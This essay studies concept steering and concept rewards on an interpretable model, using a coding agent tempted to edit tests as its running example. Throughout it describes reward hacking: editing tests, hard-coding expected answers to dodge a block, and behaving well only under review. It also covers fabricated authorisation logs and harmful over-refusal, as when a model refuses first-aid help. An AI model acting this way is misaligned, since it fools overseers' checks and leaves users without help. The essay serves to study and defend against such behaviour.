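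Requiring the probe to be at least 90% confident didn't solve the problem, as the correction still spoiled more than half of the right decisions it was applied to. The correction worked better on Qwen3-8B, where it fixed 38 of 87 errors of one kind, turned 14 into other mistakes and spoiled no right decisions. However, it was applied to only six right decisions there, too few to establish that it is safe.

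The choice of direction mattered in five of the seven models. In Mistral-7B, random directions of the same size produced a larger average gain than the one chosen to correct the error. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also cites a study by Tan and colleagues in which a steering vector worked on some inputs but had a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect on others. A developer therefore can't assume that a direction with a sensible label will have the intended effect at a new decision point.

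Researchers are also applying steering to agents over longer tasks. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) uses it to keep each agent in a team to its own role, and warns that steering indiscriminately may disturb behaviour that needs no correction. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) steers agents in the middle and later layers, using the largest strength that keeps the next-token probabilities close enough to the originals. Both methods are meant to help agents do their work better, rather than to stop an agent that can gain by cheating.

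### Ten decisions in one task

In the earlier two-option example, removing the contribution of "passing the check" raised the agent's chance of repairing the program from 67% to 79%. The 79% figure assumes the exact edit at the concept layer, not Guide Labs' own form of steering.

Suppose the agent faces the same choice ten times in a task, and the choices are independent. Its chance of never editing the test is 0.668^10, or about 1.8%, without the correction and 0.786^10, or about 9.0%, with it. The corrected agent still edits the test at least once in about 91% of tasks, even though the developer has removed the concept's influence on every decision.

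The agent would need about a 99.5% chance of choosing the repair each time to have a 95% chance of choosing it in all ten decisions. The repair's logit would have to be 5.3 higher than the edit's, but after the suppression it is only 1.3 higher. To close that gap by amplifying "the user's instruction", the developer would have to raise that concept's contribution from 0.9 to about 4.9.

A limit on steering strength that protects fluency might allow a weak correction but block the one that the task requires. Raising the chance of a repair from 67% to 79% produces a KL divergence of about 0.04 between the original and steered probabilities. The task requires raising it to 99.5%, which produces a divergence of about 1.12, some 30 times as much.

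Assuming the decisions are independent probably makes the result look worse than it would be in practice. If the first repair works, the agent may have no further reason to edit the test. If all ten decisions always went the same way, the chance of never editing it would rise from 67% to 79%, the same as for one decision. But failed repairs could make editing the test more tempting at each later decision, so a developer can't calculate the effect on a whole task from the effect on a single decision.

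### What the agent does after the correction

After a correction, the agent's context still contains its earlier plan. If it has written that the expected value looks outdated, it will read that sentence again at the next decision. The exact edit comes after the last transformer layer, so it changes the token the model writes but not the internal states already stored for earlier text, which later tokens can still draw on. Steering in earlier layers also changes what the model stores from then on, but the old sentence remains in the context.

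Telling the agent to reconsider adds a competing message. This may be enough if the agent has made an honest mistake, as when Gemma was shown its own doubtful claims in RLFR. It may have little effect on an agent that already knows it is doing wrong. In the July attack on Hugging Face, some agents recognised that it was unethical and joined anyway.

A developer can return the agent to a point before it formed the plan, which removes the plan from its context, and can also restore the files. But this doesn't retrieve messages the agent has sent or undo changes on someone else's server. The agent may also form the same plan again, because its weights and the difficulty of the task haven't changed.

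If the agent is blocked from changing the test file, it could still reach the same result by writing the expected answers into the program. When the agent chooses which file to open, this cheat looks the same as a repair, because both involve opening the program. A correction that raises the chance of opening the program from 67% to 79% could therefore also raise the chance of this cheat.

### Checking that a correction lasted

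Reading the concept again at the corrected point shows the developer very little. If the correction set the activation of "passing the check" to zero, the reading there is zero by construction. Amplification has a similar problem, because mid-training directly rewarded Steerling-8B for reporting an injected concept as active. It is more useful to read the concept at the next few decision points, after the developer has stopped steering, preferably with a probe that was not used in the correction. If the concept is active again when the agent next chooses a file, the correction changed one step but not the agent's tendency to decide with that concept.

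To find out whether the edit made a difference, the developer can restore the agent to the same point and let it continue with and without the edit. One run of each kind isn't enough, since the uncorrected agent would have repaired the program two times out of three anyway. The developer would need about 225 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between repair rates of 67% and 79% at the 5% significance level. Adding runs with a random direction of the same size would show whether the concept mattered or whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

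The developer should also let each run finish, then inspect every changed file and run hidden tests, because the agent may have made the edit ten steps later or found a way around the correction. It is just as important to apply the correction to some runs that would have gone well without it, and to measure the damage as a share of the decisions the correction reached. For Phi-3.5-mini, the 52 spoiled decisions were 20% of all the decisions the model had originally got right, but 56% of the ones the correction reached.

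## Whether a rewarded concept is the reason for the act

Suppose a developer has trained the coding agent with a contribution reward, and the training seems to have worked. The agent repairs programs, "the user's instruction" contributes strongly to its choices, and newly trained probes detect nothing suspicious. These readings are evidence about what causes the agent's choices. The developer would like to conclude that the agent leaves the tests alone because the user wants a working program, but "because" can introduce either a cause or a reason.

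### Causes, motives and justifications

A cause is anything that helped bring the act about. If the agent opened the program because it came first in a directory listing, the listing was a cause of the choice, but nothing in it counted in favor of the program. Some philosophers use "explanatory reason" this broadly, so that it can cover anything that features in any explanation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Reasons for Action*).

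The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes two narrower kinds of reason. A normative reason favours or justifies an act, as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge it. A motivating reason is something the agent takes to favour the act and is guided by. If the coding agent misreads a message as permission to change the test, the supposed permission is its motivating reason, but no permission exists to justify the change. The encyclopedia's older entry, *Reasons for Action: Justification vs. Explanation*, describes a character, Galahad, whose false beliefs and indefensible aims explain what he does without justifying it.

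Kant's shopkeeper, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), has the opposite problem. He charges an inexperienced customer the fair price, but only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. There is a normative reason to charge the fair price, but it isn't the reason he acts on. The philosopher Julia Markovits argued in 2010 that an act has moral worth when the reasons that motivate it are the ones that justify it. By that standard, the agent that repairs the program because developers catch edits to tests is in the same position as the shopkeeper.

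In her work on moral worth, Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. She thinks Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim as a person, although he would never call it his duty. If she is right, a developer should be wary of rewarding a concept like "ethics". An agent can respond to what makes an act right without thinking about morality, and it can do something wrong even while thinking about morality at length.

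Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) argues that a person acts for a reason only if that reason caused the act. A person can have a reason for an act, and perform the act, without acting for that reason. This supports Guide Labs' interest in whether a concept contributes to a decision, rather than only whether it is present. Davidson also thought a reason has two parts, an attitude in favour of acts of some kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. A single activation for "harm to the user" doesn't show whether the agent is trying to avoid harm, trying to cause it, or only expecting it.

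Davidson later pointed out that a desire and belief can cause an act without being the reason for it. In an example from 1973, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and realises that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he didn't let go for that reason.

Some philosophers would deny that a language model has any motivating reasons. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) describes a human capacity to reflect on what to do, and this reflection itself moves people to act. *Reasons for action* (Wiland, 2015) notes that people typically know their own reasons in a first-personal way, whereas a model's account of its reasons may not match its computation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reserves "moral agency" for the capacity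 to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's conduct.

A developer can leave responsibility aside and use a working definition. A consideration is the model's motivating reason if it guides the choice, so that the choice still follows it when other things that usually go with it are absent. This is weaker than what philosophers mean by a motivating reason, but a developer can test whether a consideration meets it, and it bears directly on how the agent will behave.

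### The steps from a contribution to a reason

Suppose that "the user's instruction" contributed to the repair and that the developer rewarded the contribution. To conclude that the agent acts for the reason the developer cares about, the developer needs five premises:

1. The reading is faithful, so the concept contributed to the choice by the amount reported.
2. The description is complete, so the variable carries nothing important that its name leaves out.
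3. The library contains the considerations that matter to the decision.
4. The contribution has the role of a reason, so the concept counts for the act in the agent's decision instead of merely triggering it.
5. The link between the consideration and the act holds outside training.

Steerling-8B's concept layer gives good reason to consider a reading faithful, but only for the last step of the computation. The model's expectation of a review could already have determined the act in an earlier layer.

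The developer can test this by removing every mention of a review from the input. If the choice and the contribution both stay the same, the expectation of a review is a poor explanation of either. The developer has to repeat the test after training, because rewarding the reading may move an influence somewhere the reading doesn't detect it.

### When the name leaves something out

A concept's activation can be faithful to the model's computation even when the concept's name is misleading. Guide Labs calls this concept leakage and cites Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) for the term. An activation in Steerling-8B can take any value between 0 and 1, so its exact size can carry information beyond what the concept's name describes.

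Suppose the activation of "the user's instruction" is 0.9 when the task mentions a code review and 0.6 when it doesn't, although the instruction is the same. If a full activation would add 1.0 to the difference between repairing the program and editing the test, the concept contributes 0.9 or 0.6. In the earlier two-option example, the other sources add up to −0.2, so the chance of a repair is 67% when the task mentions a review and 60% when it doesn't.

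Every number here is exact, and removing the concept would change the logits by the predicted amount. But a third of the contribution under review depends on the review itself, which isn't clear from the name. A contribution reward that worked through the reading term of the gradient could strengthen either that third or the rest.

According to Guide Labs, leakage arises when the model predicts text from its own concept activations, because training pushes those activations to encode anything that improves the prediction, including information outside the labels. To limit this, the team replaces the model's activations with the labelled concepts, always at the start of training and less often later. In reinforcement learning, the agent writes new text that has no labels, so a developer could keep this safeguard only by labelling every attempt.

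Those labels would come from Guide Labs' annotator, a smaller model trained to recognise the concepts in a passage. Another language model rated the relevance of the annotator's labels to new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 meant that the concept was moderately present. Labels of this quality are adequate for describing what a passage is about, but they can't establish that a variable encodes nothing else.

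Guide Labs acknowledges that its study with human annotators tested the method of naming concepts, not each individual concept, and that users would still need to audit particular concepts. Auditing all 33,732 would be a huge job, but a developer who rewards three concepts needs to audit only those three. For "the user's instruction", the audit could keep the instruction fixed while changing the reviewer, the deadline or the user's name, and record whether the activation changes. Such an audit would find only the leaks that someone thought to look for.

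### What the library covers

An accurate name doesn't help if the consideration that matters isn't in the library. The library's concepts describe the content of text, largely because of how Guide Labs built it. A language model tagged millions of passages, and Guide Labs grouped the tags into concepts. For code, the tags covered the programming language, design pattern, algorithmic structure, role in the software and style of documentation. None of these categories covers what the programmer had permission to change, or whether a passing test shows that the program works.

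The resulting concepts are 38% science, 15% technology, 15% social sciences and 8% medicine. Guide Labs says these proportions reflect the training text, not a judgment about which subjects matter. Drawing concepts from the training text is sensible for a library that describes documents, but one used to reward decisions would need to start from the decisions.

The library includes eight "alignment-relevant" labels, about one in every 4,200, which seem to be what a concept reward needs. Guide Labs defined these separately from the main library, along with about 80 labels for tone and 38 for references to demographic groups. A language model then chose which of the eight were relevant to each passage.

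Whether a label is relevant to a passage still depends on what the passage is about. A label for deception, if the group has one, would be relevant to a lie, a novel about a con artist and a leaflet on avoiding fraud. A model trained on such labels could learn to detect text about deception without learning to detect when it is itself deceiving someone. The labels are also positive-only, so a missing label doesn't mean that anyone checked for the category and found it absent.

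The best defence of the proposal is that Guide Labs defines concepts more broadly than its current library covers. The definition includes stylistic and functional attributes, such as sarcasm or step-by-step reasoning, as long as a person can recognise them. A programmer could recognise "changing the check instead of the thing it checks" in an agent's trajectory, so a developer could label examples and add it to the library. So although the library premise fails for Steerling-8B, a later model could satisfy it for a narrow job.

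For a broader job, the developer would first have to know which considerations will come up. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that test the moral abilities of language models. It counted only one that required models to extract the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information. Almost all the others used scenarios that already highlighted those details. There is therefore little evidence about which considerations models notice in the kind of unedited material an agent works with.

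### A topic can't count for or against anything

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), Max and Caroline are deciding whether to have dinner at a restaurant called the Alcove. Caroline mentions that it serves onion rings the size of doughnuts, which counts in favor of going, and Max mentions that parking is difficult at that time of day, which counts against it. The topic of onion rings is not a reason by itself, because Caroline could also have raised it by saying that the Alcove no longer serves them, which would not be a reason to go.

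*Explaining Reasons* analyses a normative reason for an act as an explanation of why the act would be good in some way. Unlike a topic, an explanation can be true or false. Guide Labs calls a concept a "human-understandable topic", and most of the concepts in its library fit that description.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) treats identifying a morally relevant feature, weighing its importance and assigning a moral reason to it as separate parts of moral competence. The presence of a concept is some evidence that the model has identified a feature, and the concept's contribution is something like a weight. Neither shows which claim about the feature the model is relying on.

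Consent shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent is about to delete old files from a shared drive, and "user consent" is active in each of these situations:

| What has happened | Does consent count for deleting the files? |
|---|---|
| The user agreed to the deletion | Yes |
| The user refused, and the agent is looking for a way around the refusal | No, the refusal counts against it |
| Another agent falsely reported that the user had agreed | It may motivate the agent, but it doesn't justify the deletion |

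Guide Labs had a language model judge whether concepts were present in passages, and told it to give the top mark, 5 out of 5, when a passage discusses the concept explicitly. Passages about a refusal and an agreement could therefore both get the top mark for consent. A contribution reward can't fix this by itself. If the agent is drafting a log entry that makes the deletion look authorised, the concept "user consent" may well make it more likely to delete the files, and the developer would reward that contribution.

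A developer could replace the topic with two claims, "the user has agreed to this act" and "the user has refused this act", and reward the first for pushing towards the act and the second for pushing away from it. This would substantially improve on the proposal as Guide Labs describes it, and nothing in the design of the concept layer rules it out. It would not help with the false report, because the agent could sincerely rely on an agreement that never happened, so the developer would have to check with the user.

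### Right concepts, wrong relation

A claim also relates concepts to one another, but the concept layer only adds up their contributions. For example, the instructions "You may change the program but not the test" and "You may change the test but not the program" both involve permission, prohibition, a program and a test. If these four concepts have the same activations in both cases, they contribute the same total to the choice between the files. Suppose that total is +0.5, slightly in favour of the program, and that an obedient agent needs a difference of +3 after the first instruction and −3 after the second. The unnamed concepts and the residual would then have to supply +2.5 in the first case and −3.5 in the second. The agent's understanding of which file it may change would therefore lie entirely outside the named concepts. The developer would see all the right concepts active in both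 cases, even if the agent had swapped the permissions.

The transformer could work out the relation before the concept layer and pass on a single concept, such as "the user permits a change to the test". The library would then need a concept for each combination that matters. With 20 kinds of act, 10 kinds of thing affected and 5 user attitudes, that would be 1,000 concepts. Steerling-8B already has far more than that, so the number isn't prohibitive for an agent with a limited job. Finding enough labelled examples of each combination would probably be harder than fitting the concepts into the library.

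### When a concept contributes but isn't the reason

Suppose the developer has done all this, and the library contains the claim "the user could come to harm" with an accurate and complete description. In training, this concept regularly contributed to refusing dangerous requests. A user with a deep cut then asks how to stop the bleeding. The concept becomes active and again pushes the model towards a refusal, although refusing makes harm more likely.

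As with the climber on the rope, the thought of harm caused the refusal but did not count in favour of refusing. A developer could catch the problem by including training tasks in which preventing harm requires the model to help. However, for any two tokens, a concept in Steerling-8B always favours the same one, so the library might also need a concept like "refusing would leave the user in danger".

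The shopkeeper's case is harder. Suppose every training task in which the user could come to harm had a grader that penalised harm. The agent may have learned to avoid harm only because graders look for it. The concept "the user could come to harm" would be active in the right cases and push the decision in the right direction, perhaps by the same amount as in an agent that avoids harm for its own sake. The two agents differ in why the concept has this effect, and that reason may depend on computation before the concept layer.

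A developer could add "a grader will check this" to the library and penalise its contribution. That would help if the consideration appears in the concept layer as a separate concept, but not if it has already influenced the decision by activating the harm concept.

The developer doesn't need the agent to deserve moral credit. Many people charge fair prices from mixed motives, and a shopkeeper who always expects to be found out is safe to buy from. But he is reliable only while honesty benefits him. If an agent will sometimes work without a grader, or may become able to fool one, the developer needs to know what it does when honesty doesn't benefit it.

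### Evidence on right answers and right reasons

The same problem arises for models trained in the ordinary way. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) argues that a model that reaches a correct answer for the wrong reasons is unreliable in new or ambiguous situations. Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for appropriate reasons). According to an article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they argue in *Nature* that existing tests don't prove competence. They think such proof would probably be the best evidence that a model will behave well at scale.

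*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) offers the more optimistic evidence. Philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of various dilemmas should cover, and earlier researchers had marked models' essays against these lists. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write lists too. On 100 cases, the lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68% to 72% for the same models' essays.

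The essays had evidently made the models look less knowledgeable than they were. But the lists written by four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, covered 81% to 86% of the points, and two of these models beat one of the leading models. Either listing considerations is easy or the automated judge scored too leniently. In both cases, the result is about whether models know which considerations exist. Zhu and Lazar say that writing a list and organising a reasonable answer are different tasks, and neither task required the models to act.

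Other work suggests a gap between what models understand and what they do. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that a model's grasp of moral concepts doesn't predict whether its behaviour will conform to them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared 13 models using a scale of stages of moral reasoning. The models' justifications were mostly at the two highest stages, whereas human adults are most often at the fourth. Some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that belonged to a lower stage.

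In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested whether agents' choices follow the considerations in a situation. They wrote three scenarios, each ending in a single choice. An agent at a chemical plant can stop a leak or wait for a legal review, a support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and an agent at a financial service can answer a question about data or send a link. Each scenario had five paraphrases with the same morally relevant facts, five levels of stakes, and versions in which everyone affected and everyone in authority favours one option. They ran nine models 10,500 times each.

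Some choices did depend on the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial and in 2% when it was half the customer's monthly pension. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, raising the stakes moved choices mostly in one direction or left them about the same.

Paraphrasing alone also changed how often each model took an action by at least 46 percentage points in at least one combination of scenario and stakes, and by as much as 99 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the largest changes among 15 comparisons per model, so they exaggerate the typical effect. But if rewording can reverse an agent's choice, the consideration that stayed the same doesn't fully explain that choice.

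The versions in which everyone agreed came closest to testing whether a model acts for the right reason. In the financial scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the information when the case was ambiguous, which could look like a commitment to openness for the customer's benefit. But it sometimes still insisted on disclosing details in the clear cases, where the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. It chose the agreed option in about 72% of them. GPT-5.4 always chose that option in the clear cases, although it was unstable in the ambiguous ones. A strong contribution from "openness" to Claude's disclosures would therefore have been poor evidence that it was disclosing for the customer's benefit.

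Libert and colleagues measured only behaviour, in a small sample of three scripted scenarios. Their results leave open two explanations of the instability. A model may have a stable policy that surface wording partly hides, or it may have no policy beyond its responses to particular wordings. A concept reward is more likely to work in the first case, because the concept could stand for something stable. In the second, the same concept might contribute to a choice in one paraphrase and be irrelevant in the next.

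### Testing what the coding agent follows

For the coding agent, a developer can separate the consideration from the topic by using the two instructions that swap the program and the test. The words are nearly identical, so an agent that responds only to the topic will behave in much the same way after both. The developer can also change whether the agent expects a review. This gives four situations, and three agents might edit the test at these invented rates:

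| Edits to the test are | Agent expects a review | Follows the permission | Follows it only under review | Responds to the topic |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forbidden | Yes | 2% | 2% | 45% |
| Forbidden | No | 3% | 40% | 45% |
| Permitted | Yes | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Permitted | No | 90% | 91% | 45% |

The agent that follows the permission and the agent that follows it only under review look alike in three of the four situations. Most training tasks would resemble the first or third row, because a developer scores the agent's work during training. The developer would need about 140 runs in each situation to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 10% at the 5% significance level. Each situation should also use several paraphrases, because wording strongly affected what Libert and colleagues' agents did.

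Even with these results, the developer would not know whether the agent follows the rewarded concept. To find out, the developer can suppress the concept "the user forbids this edit" and repeat the test. For the agent that follows the permission, the gap between permitted and forbidden edits was 88 points under review. If the gap nearly disappears and the agent's work on unrelated tasks doesn't change, the concept probably carries the information that guides the choice. If the gap stays at 88 points, the agent is using something else to follow the permission, and the developer has been rewarding a concept that doesn't affect the choice.

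The harm example needs the same design, with tasks that vary the possible harm and the presence of a grader separately. If possible harm makes the agent 60 points less likely to take an action when a grader is present, but only 5 points less likely when it expects no grader, the agent is behaving like the shopkeeper. If the drop is about 60 points in both cases, that is good evidence against the shopkeeper's motive, provided the agent believed there was no grader in the second case.

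That belief may be hard to produce. In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents acted on their belief in a scorer that OpenAI had never implemented. An agent that suspects a hidden review in every task will leave the test alone whether or not it cares about the user's instruction. A developer could read a concept such as "someone will check this" in both conditions, as long as the concept played no part in the reward. If the reading is equally high when the agent has been told that nobody will look, telling it so has not changed its expectation of being checked.

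Libert and colleagues advise against using their own scores as a reward for now, because models might learn rigid rules with explicit exceptions instead of sensitivity to the situation. A developer who finds a failure and adds these tests to the training tasks could have a similar problem, since an agent trained on many swapped instructions could learn only to parse permissions about files. The developer could therefore keep some considerations out of training entirely, such as a customer's privacy or the harm a mistake would cause, and test whether the agent's choices take those into account too.
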